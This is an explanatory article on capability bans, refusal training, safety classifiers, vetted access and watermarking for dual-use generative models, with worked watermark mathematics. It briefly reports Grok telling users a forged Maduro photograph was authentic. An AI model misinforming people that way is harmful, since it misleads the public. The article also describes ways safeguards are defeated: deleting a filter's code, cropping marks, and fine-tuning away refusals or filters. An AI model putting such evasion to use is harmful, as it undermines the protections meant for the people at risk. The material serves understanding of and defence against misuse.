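# Capability bans and provenance controls for dual-use generative models

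## What are the two approaches, and what are they meant to prevent?

A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce new text, code, images, audio or video. Almost all such models are dual-use, meaning the same model can serve legitimate and harmful purposes, such as drafting marketing emails and fraudulent ones. Companies and governments deal with the harmful uses in two ways. A capability restriction stops a model from producing some kind of output, or keeps some people from using the model. It is called a capability ban when a law imposes it on a kind of system or a class of users. A provenance control leaves the capability in place but lets people check where the output came from, for example by hiding a pattern in the pixels of every picture the model makes.

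### Three requests to one image generator

Suppose three people use OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5. One asks for a mock-up of an advertisement. Another asks for a fake press photograph of a head of state under arrest. The third uploads a picture of a colleague and asks it to remove her clothes.

The product is meant for work like the mock-up. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI quotes the head of product at the AI firm Higgsfield on how much precise editing matters in film and advertising. A restriction aimed at forgeries and intimate images should let the mock-up through, but filters also produce false positives, blocking legitimate requests as misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, reported that an earlier OpenAI generator, DALL-E 2, returned a policy warning to a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a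 funny hat. A mark burdens the advertiser much less, because she still gets her picture, with an invisible pattern in it and a signed note in the file.

The forged arrest has a real precedent. On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Ian Weber, an AI art enthusiast in Spain with fewer than 100 followers on X, asked Google's image generator for a grainy picture of Maduro in the hands of American troops. Weber said in *Never expected this* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by The Star, that he cropped off Google's visible mark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement. The picture drew millions of views, and many posts presented it as the first photograph of Maduro in custody.

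A restriction that blocked Weber's prompt would have kept him from getting this picture from this supplier. Google's invisible mark, SynthID, helped news agencies debunk the picture quickly, but the picture kept spreading. A mark helps only people who check for it with the right tool. Some users instead asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, which told them the image was authentic. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found copies in which Google's search tool detected no SynthID mark, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or screenshotted the original.

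A mark does very little for the colleague, because the picture humiliates her even when people check it and learn that it is fake. Protecting her requires stopping the model from producing the picture. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, separates harms to particular people, such as intimate images of a real person, from harms spread across society, such as disinformation.

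From late December 2025, X users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok then posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that this count does not separate edited photographs of real people from invented figures. On 9 January Grok's developer, xAI, limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted the undressing of real people.

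The restrictions had an effect but were incomplete. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, and that the share had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January. Attire is a rough measure of abuse, since a swimsuit picture may be harmless and a picture of someone fully clothed may be cruel, but a fall that large is hard to attribute to chance. The restrictions did not close off Grok's own website and app, which would still produce far more explicit images than X allowed.

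OpenAI places tighter controls on its generator. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the product's safety document, reports results for prompts that OpenAI staff designed to break the company's rules. For the higher-scoring of the two versions, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, 10.4% produced a harmless picture, and 0.52% got a forbidden image through. Of the political prompts, the safeguards blocked 9.2%, 90.4% produced a picture that the automated grading counted as safe, and 0.35% got a forbidden image through. These are good figures for a restriction, but they don't show how often the safeguards wrongly block legitimate users such as advertisers, because the test included only prompts written to cause trouble.

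### Dual use, weights and access

The term "dual use" once referred mainly to technologies with both peaceful and military applications, such as nuclear physics. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early and much broader survey of the problem, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) used it for beneficial and harmful ends in general, and argued that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that finds security holes in software can help the software's owner fix them or help an attacker exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels needs little change to deliver explosives. They therefore thought it may be impossible for researchers to avoid building things that other people can use for harm.

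A capability is something a system can do when someone asks in the right way, whether or not its developer intended it. A capability alone is seldom dangerous. Anderljung and Hazell recount how, in 2021, two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of MegaSyn, a drug discovery model. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known nerve agents such as VX. To use one as a weapon, somebody would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it, and each of these steps needs capabilities unrelated to AI.

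Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that people disagree about what is harmful and that the word is political, and they keep to cases that most people would condemn.

How much control a developer has over a capability depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that store what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives a recent example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026 and released as open weights eleven days later. Under gated access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive outputs, and the provider can filter and log the traffic, refuse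 a request or close an account. Brundage and colleagues raised this arrangement in 2018 as a way to spread a capability widely while limiting abuse, and asked how long it could last as computing power and expertise became easier to get.

Both approaches are harder to apply to models with open weights. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could run at home, came with a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

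### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe the stages of misuse as the Misuse Chain. An actor gains the necessary capabilities, from AI and from elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, often by putting content in front of people. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the culprit, compensating the victim or changing the rules. Interventions can target each stage by altering the capabilities, reducing the harm or improving the response.

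In the Maduro case, the capabilities were an image generator and an account on X. The harm came through people who believed the picture, and a label or a quick fact-check could reduce it. X might have responded by suspending the account or adding a rule for posts about breaking news.

Society deals with most wrongdoing late. The police mainly investigate crimes, and seldom take away in advance everything a criminal might use. Anderljung and Hazell think this makes sense because people who act later know more. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best ways to break into a network may be a criminal or the person in charge of defending it, and the provider sees only the question. A phishing email, written to trick a particular reader into giving up a password, can look much like an ordinary sales pitch until someone sends it. Acting early therefore hinders honest users along with criminals. Society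 makes exceptions when acting late does not help. Nobody can undo a nerve-gas attack, so treaties restrict the chemicals themselves. An intimate image does far less harm, but once it is public, any response also comes too late for the person in it.

### The instruments

Capability restrictions act on the first link of the chain. There are five main sorts:

- Developers can leave material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for DALL-E 2, so that the model is bad at producing it.
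- Providers can refuse a request before generation starts, which for Images 2.5 means that a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy.
- Providers can filter what goes in and what comes out, usually with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous.
- Providers can limit users, by checking identities, turning away known scammers or closing the accounts of people who keep asking for forbidden things.
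- Legislators can ban a kind of system, such as nudification systems, which make intimate images of a real person without that person's consent, or they can impose an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national.

The provenance controls are fewer:

- A watermark is a pattern built into the content itself, invisible to people and detectable with a key.
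- A content credential is a cryptographically signed record in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content, which states how someone made the file, usually in the format of an industry standard called C2PA.
- A provider log is a store of past outputs, against which the provider can compare a suspicious text or picture.

NIST mentions logs only in a footnote, because few researchers have yet studied how well they scale or how they affect privacy. Providers now combine watermarks and credentials because the two have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a credential can carry a detailed history but may be destroyed by a screenshot or a change of file format, while a watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive such changes. OpenAI has released a public tool that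 checks for both. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, since someone may have removed them.

Lawmakers tend to call all of this "watermarking". In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 American and European policy documents, 43 of them bills or laws. Some used the word only for invisible patterns, some also included metadata, and some meant every method of tracking content. A law that requires a "watermark" may therefore result in a metadata record that is lost the first time the content is uploaded.

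With a provenance control, the provider marks content when the model produces it, and the benefit comes later, when a platform labels the picture or an investigator traces it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore count traceable output as an intervention on capabilities, like filters and bans. They say such measures "amend" the misuse, meaning that the person still gets the forged photograph, but other people can recognise it and perhaps trace it. They give the example of a provider that can match a text to the account behind it when the police present a warrant. They also like these measures because marking a picture hardly interferes with anyone's legitimate use of it, which matters for the advertiser.

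The two approaches differ in whether the user gets nothing or a marked picture, not in how early the provider acts. In practice, one provider often applies both to the same request. OpenAI checks the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture, then marks whatever it lets through. Logs serve both purposes too, since the provider can use the records that link pictures to accounts to decide which accounts to close.

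### Why cryptography is the usual comparison

People debating these instruments often compare them to past government controls on cryptography, the technique of scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Brundage and colleagues drew the comparison in 2018. Ciphers, like AI models, are algorithms that run on general-purpose computers, so customs officers have no physical object to stop. They have a very wide range of lawful uses, and they protect people as well as helping some to do harm. Governments might therefore default to the controls they had already tried on cryptography, including export controls. Brundage and colleagues thought this might be a path to avoid, "or at least take very cautiously". More recently, *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, applies the comparison to government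 controls on the newest AI models. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because nobody can recall a cipher or a set of weights once it is published, whereas a provider that controls access to its model can change the terms at any time.

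## How can a capability be removed from a model or kept from its users?

Developers restrict a capability mainly in four ways. They can filter the training data to try to keep the capability from forming. They can also leave it in the model and try to control who uses it, and for what, through refusal training, safety classifiers and limiting access to vetted users.

### Filtering the training data

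A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of text. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of this text. Removing a dangerous capability is harder because the developer wants the model to lose its knowledge of one subject but keep its knowledge of related ones.

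In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering dual-use biology out of the training data would work. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Their strong filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a weaker filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

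To see what the models had failed to learn, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no clear damage.

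In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a few dangerous lines. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the trend may not hold at the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

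Developers of specialised biology models also filter their training data, usually by leaving out viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on protein sequences with and without the viral ones. Larger models are better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein, but models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, compared with 99% for all others. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, however, so a good average can hide virus families on which filtering has much less effect.

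Hacking has proved harder to filter out. Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

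Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and asked it to write a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, published by The Next Web, that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's gain over K3.

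Moonshot's paired figures are valuable because readers can learn little about a filter from the filtered model's score alone. The developers of Beam, another recent model, also excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' working methods, and added refusal training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the result as "competent but clearly bounded" at autonomous hacking, but readers cannot tell from that rating alone whether Beam would have been better at hacking without the filter.

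### Why facts may be easier to filter than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. If a model has never read about an unusual property of some virus, it can seldom work that property out through general reasoning. Writing an exploit, however, takes not only some specialist knowledge but also the ability to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in odd circumstances and keep trying after a failure, which a model learns from ordinary programming. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview to strong coding and reasoning. A developer could filter out all of these abilities only by filtering out programming, which is much of what its customers pay for.

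Evidence also suggests that filtering does little against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other groups that removed toxic text from training data and found that their models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour before later training can teach it to recognise and avoid such behaviour. According to *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), keyword filters remove specific facts or historical events more easily than viewpoints or abstract ideas, which require a trained classifier. The paper mainly warns that a censor could use the same tools to make a model ignorant of an event.

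However, the biology and hacking experiments also differed in when filtering began and what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the first day of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the K3 base and filtered only the later stages, so anything K3 had already learned about security stayed. The biology test mostly measures recall, while the hacking test requires a long piece of work. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to filter security material from the start of pretraining and then run Moonshot's test. Until then, the distinction between facts and skills is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the results.

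Even when filtering keeps a model from learning a fact, the model may still be able to use that fact if it appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Connecting a model to a search engine may therefore restore some of what the filter took away, although a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model's help.

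Filtering sensitive material out of the training data denies the capability to everyone, including legitimate users such as vaccine researchers and people who audit old software for security holes. Two proposals would keep it available to trusted users. A provider could store the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the filtered model to it only for those users. Or it could use a training method that gathers the dual-use knowledge into one part of the model, then delete that part from a copy. A single training run would then produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this second method on models of 64 million and 254 million parameters and presents it as a proof of concept.

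### Training the model to refuse

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Often, people compare possible answers, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This changes how the model responds to requests much more than what it can do. Jain and co-authors, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe such training as adding a "wrapper" to capabilities that remain underneath.

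A model that refuses a request can still offer something useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a user asking the standard version of GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The model may decline and offer instead to write a scanner that checks whether a company's systems contain the flaw, or rules for spotting an attack in its logs. A defender who only wants to know whether to install an update loses little, but one who has to convince a doubtful manager that the flaw is serious may need the exploit itself.

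Some developers also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such technique, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. At first the two methods did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also stopped models from answering when they were given the relevant passage. But when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special connection to biology, circuit breaking soon stopped working but filtering remained effective. Companies routinely train models further on their own documents, so a company could disable circuit breaking by accident.

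Refusals block some honest users because, as with the question about breaking into a network, the model sees the request but not who sent it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "asymmetry problem". Asking users to explain their purpose helps only a little. A model that trusts the explanation will help attackers who claim to be defenders, while ignoring it means refusing people the model should help.

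### Classifiers and the safety margin

A safety classifier screens requests and answers without changing the main model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations.

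Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look, from plainly harmless (fixing a broken button on a web page) through ambiguous (searching a program for vulnerabilities) to plainly harmful (building a chain of exploits). Fable 5's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that Anthropic believes are probably harmless. The company calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

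Anthropic wants a margin because a classifier makes mistakes near any line it draws. Suppose a coding service receives a million requests, 100 of which are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3% stops nine more dangerous requests and about 20,000 more legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but the same pattern occurs wherever dangerous requests are rare. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm those nine requests could do. A provider might reasonably use it to block help with attacks on power grids, but not to block rude poems.

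A wide margin can also limit the harm when someone gets past the safeguards. Researchers keep finding ways around both refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless requests. Anthropic distinguishes these minor failures from ones that release a specific harmful behaviour and, worst of all, ones that release a whole class of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* reported on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found a failure of the worst kind in Fable 5.

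This protection also blocks some of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic retrained a classifier to end the US government's export order of June 2026, and the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. To reduce the disruption, Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The post does not give the share of harmless requests that the margin blocks, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation above with real figures.

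### Access for vetted users

Vetting addresses the asymmetry problem by establishing who is asking. The best-known vetting programme is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

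Anthropic's initial update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. The slow part of the work was now checking each flaw, telling the software's maintainers about it and waiting for a repair. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so limiting access gives defenders a head start that helps only to the extent that they can repair flaws in that time.

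In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but it favours large organisations over small ones.

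Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a broader scheme that now exists alongside it, with three levels of access, announced on 6 October, that security teams can apply for. At these levels Anthropic relaxes the classifiers that block most cybersecurity work in its publicly available models. Glasswing's members move into a level called Specialized Access. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), points out that applicants accept closer monitoring of what they do with the model in return.

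OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026). A verified user who sends the React request to GPT-5.5 gets a demonstration server containing the flaw and code that exploits it. In May, OpenAI added a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group of approved partners. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports that these partners face stronger identity checks and tighter account controls.

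According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocks verified users from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission. From 1 June it also required them to use a phishing-resistant login method, because a thief who steals a vetted engineer's account also gets the engineer's privileges.

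### What remains once the weights are public

Most of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the model, because the classifiers, identity checks and logs are on its servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an attacker with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no provider can monitor the activity.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it remains when they are released, but it offers little protection against someone who can modify them. Kimi K3 had little such protection to remove. In July 2026, shortly before its weights were released, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. The testers ran the American closed models with their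 safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

Filtering lasts longer because whoever has the weights must teach the model something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of further training, whereas their filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 305 million tokens of biology text. That is only roughly 1/1,800 of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo this filter would cost less than $100. Reversing the filter on their own largest protein model cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, so larger models may resist longer.

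These estimates cover only computing and assume that somebody already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suspect that good data may become the main obstacle. So a filter probably stops a curious amateur and slows a competent group, but a well-funded laboratory could get past it.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more demanding standard, under which adapting a published model to a harmful task should take more resources than starting from scratch. A small experiment in the paper came close, largely preventing a language model from being retrained to identify people's gender from text while still letting it learn to identify their profession. The filters on the biology models fall far short of this standard. Henderson and colleagues also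 argued that developers should plan for weights becoming public against their wishes. Meta had shared its Llama model only with approved applicants, but someone leaked it online.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro downloaded since November will stay as they are. Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what was already available. It did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds, but it sets no limit on how capable open models become over time, because each new model raises the baseline for judging the next.

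Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* gives a practical example. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reported that using one on its own machines for security work kept sensitive data and passwords in-house. The paper cautions that one company's experience does not show that commercial models generally fail people responding to attacks. Running the model locally also meant doing without the provider's filters and updates.

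## How do watermarks and content credentials work?

Text is the hardest kind of content to watermark. Software can slightly change the millions of colour values in a picture without anyone noticing, but changing a letter in a sentence produces a spelling mistake. The provider of a language model can still watermark its text by influencing which word comes next when several would do equally well.

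### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The weather today is cold and", an example from Raschka (2026), a model might give "grey" a probability of 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05. The server then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 selects "grey", one from 0.50 to 0.80 selects "overcast", and so on. Because the draw is random, a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

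Watermarks like Google's and Anthropic's replace this source of randomness with a cryptographic function. The provider feeds it a secret key and the last few words, and it returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The same inputs always give the same numbers, so someone with the key can recompute them for a finished text and check whether the words fit them better than chance would explain. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game would look normal, but someone who knew pi could later tell from the list of moves that the players had probably used it.

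Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains the simple case, in which the model considers several tokens equally likely. The keyed function gives each one a number, and the software picks the token with the highest. Usually the probabilities differ, and the general rule adjusts for them. If a token has probability p, and the keyed function gives it a number r between 0 and 1, the software picks the token with the largest value of

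r^(1/p)

Suppose the function returns 0.40 for "grey", 0.70 for "overcast", 0.30 for "gloomy" and 0.60 for "cloudy". The value for "grey" is 0.40² = 0.16, and the value for "overcast" is 0.70^3.33 = 0.30. The other two values are close to zero, so "overcast" has the highest value and becomes the next word. "Cloudy" has a probability of only 0.05, so its number is raised to the 20th power, and it can be chosen only when the function returns a number very close to 1.

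The exponent makes each word win exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that a word's value falls below some level x is x^p. The probabilities of all the other words add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all their values fall below x is x^(1−p). Combining the two over every level of x gives the word's chance of winning:

∫₀¹ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫₀¹ p dx = p

Over many different contexts, "grey" still comes up half the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, which a detector with the key can measure. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson later called the method the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. A drawback is that the key and the preceding words determine each word, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer unless the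 provider adds variation.

### SynthID's tournaments

Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, keeps some ordinary randomness in the choice of each token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024) describes the method. A keyed function uses the last four tokens to assign a pseudorandom 0 or 1 to every candidate for the next token. The software then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, it picks the one with the 1. If both have the same digit, it picks one of them at random.

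In Raschka's illustration, "grey" and "cloudy" get a 1 in the first round, and "overcast" and "gloomy" get a 0. The chance of "grey" then rises from 50% to 72.5%, while that of "overcast" falls from 30% to 13.5%. When the preceding four words are different, the function assigns new digits, and "overcast" may get a 1. On average these shifts cancel out, so the model uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark.

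The mark lies in how often the winning word has a 1. When the two draws are different words, each has an even chance of a 1, and the winner has a 0 only if both do. The winner therefore has a 1 three times in four. When both draws are the same word there is no contest, and that word has a 1 half the time. In the weather example the draws coincide 36.5% of the time (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05²). If they coincide 40% of the time across a whole passage, the chance of a 1 at any given place is

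0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65

Text written without the key scores a 1 only half the time.

DeepMind's system normally repeats the contest in 30 layers, with new digits for each. Running every contest would require drawing more than a billion candidates (2³⁰) per token, so the software calculates the resulting probabilities instead. Each layer adds evidence, but usually less than the one before, because the remaining candidates are less varied. In the weather example, two draws from the winners of the first layer would be the same token 55% of the time. On one of Google's open models, the 30 layers increased the time per token by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

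DeepMind also checked whether the watermark made answers worse. It sent a random share of Gemini chatbot questions to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is no more than chance would produce. Most users never click either button, so this test could miss a subtle loss of quality. But in a smaller controlled test, raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. The *Nature* paper reports that repeated answers to one question vary less with the watermark, though SynthID-Text reduces variety less than Aaronson's method for the same ease of detection. The software also switches the watermark off when a sequence of four tokens recurs within an answer, because repeating the same digits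 can push a model into loops.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* announced the text version of SynthID in May 2024. Anthropic said in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of it to comply with European Union rules on marking AI content. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, this applies worldwide to models launched since 2 August, in Anthropic's chatbot, coding tools and the interface through which other companies build on Claude.

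### How much text a detector needs

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recomputes the digits and, in the one-layer example, counts the ones. In 200 unmarked words the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. Marked text would average 130. The z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a result lies from the expected one, is then

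z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

By the usual bell-curve approximation, unmarked text scores this high about once in 90,000 times. A 20-word passage with the same proportion of ones has 13, which gives z = (13 − 10) / 2.24 = 1.34. The approximation, which is rough for so few words, implies that unmarked text scores that high about once in 11 times. The exact calculation gives once in 8, so a teacher could not fairly accuse a student on that evidence.

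The provider also has to decide how high a score must be for text to count as marked. If it requires 122 ones in 200 words, roughly one unmarked passage in 1,000 is wrongly flagged, and about one marked passage in ten is missed. That false-positive rate may be fine for an editor checking a single letter, but a platform that scanned ten million human posts would wrongly flag about 10,000. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more marked text, unless the passages are longer. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each word by using 30 layers, and DeepMind also tested a detector that gives no verdict when it is uncertain.

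Only places where the two draws differ provide evidence of the watermark, so predictable text carries little of it. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both draws are then almost always the same word, and the choice between them leaves no trace. If the draws coincided 90% of the time in a factual passage, only 52.5% of its words would score a 1, and a detector would need about 7,200 words to reach the z-score that 200 words of freer prose gave.

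Lecture notes from MIT (2026) derive the same relationship for a scheme close to Aaronson's, with two options per choice. Unmarked text scores 1 per choice on average, and marked text scores 1 + ln 2 × H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of unpredictability that runs from 0 for a certainty to 1 for an even chance. The watermark therefore adds an average of 0.69 to the score for an even choice, but only 0.06 for a choice at odds of 99 to 1.

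Code often has to be exact, so Claude's programs carry a weaker mark than its essays, except in places such as comments, where Claude can choose the wording. Proofreading leaves an even weaker mark. If Claude changes 20 words in a student's 1,000-word essay, the expected number of ones in the example rises from 500 to 503, but that number varies by about 16 either way by chance. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

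Even a strong result therefore shows only that Claude probably had a part in the text. It does not distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. Each provider has its own key, so another company's model could still have written text that scores low on Anthropic's detector.

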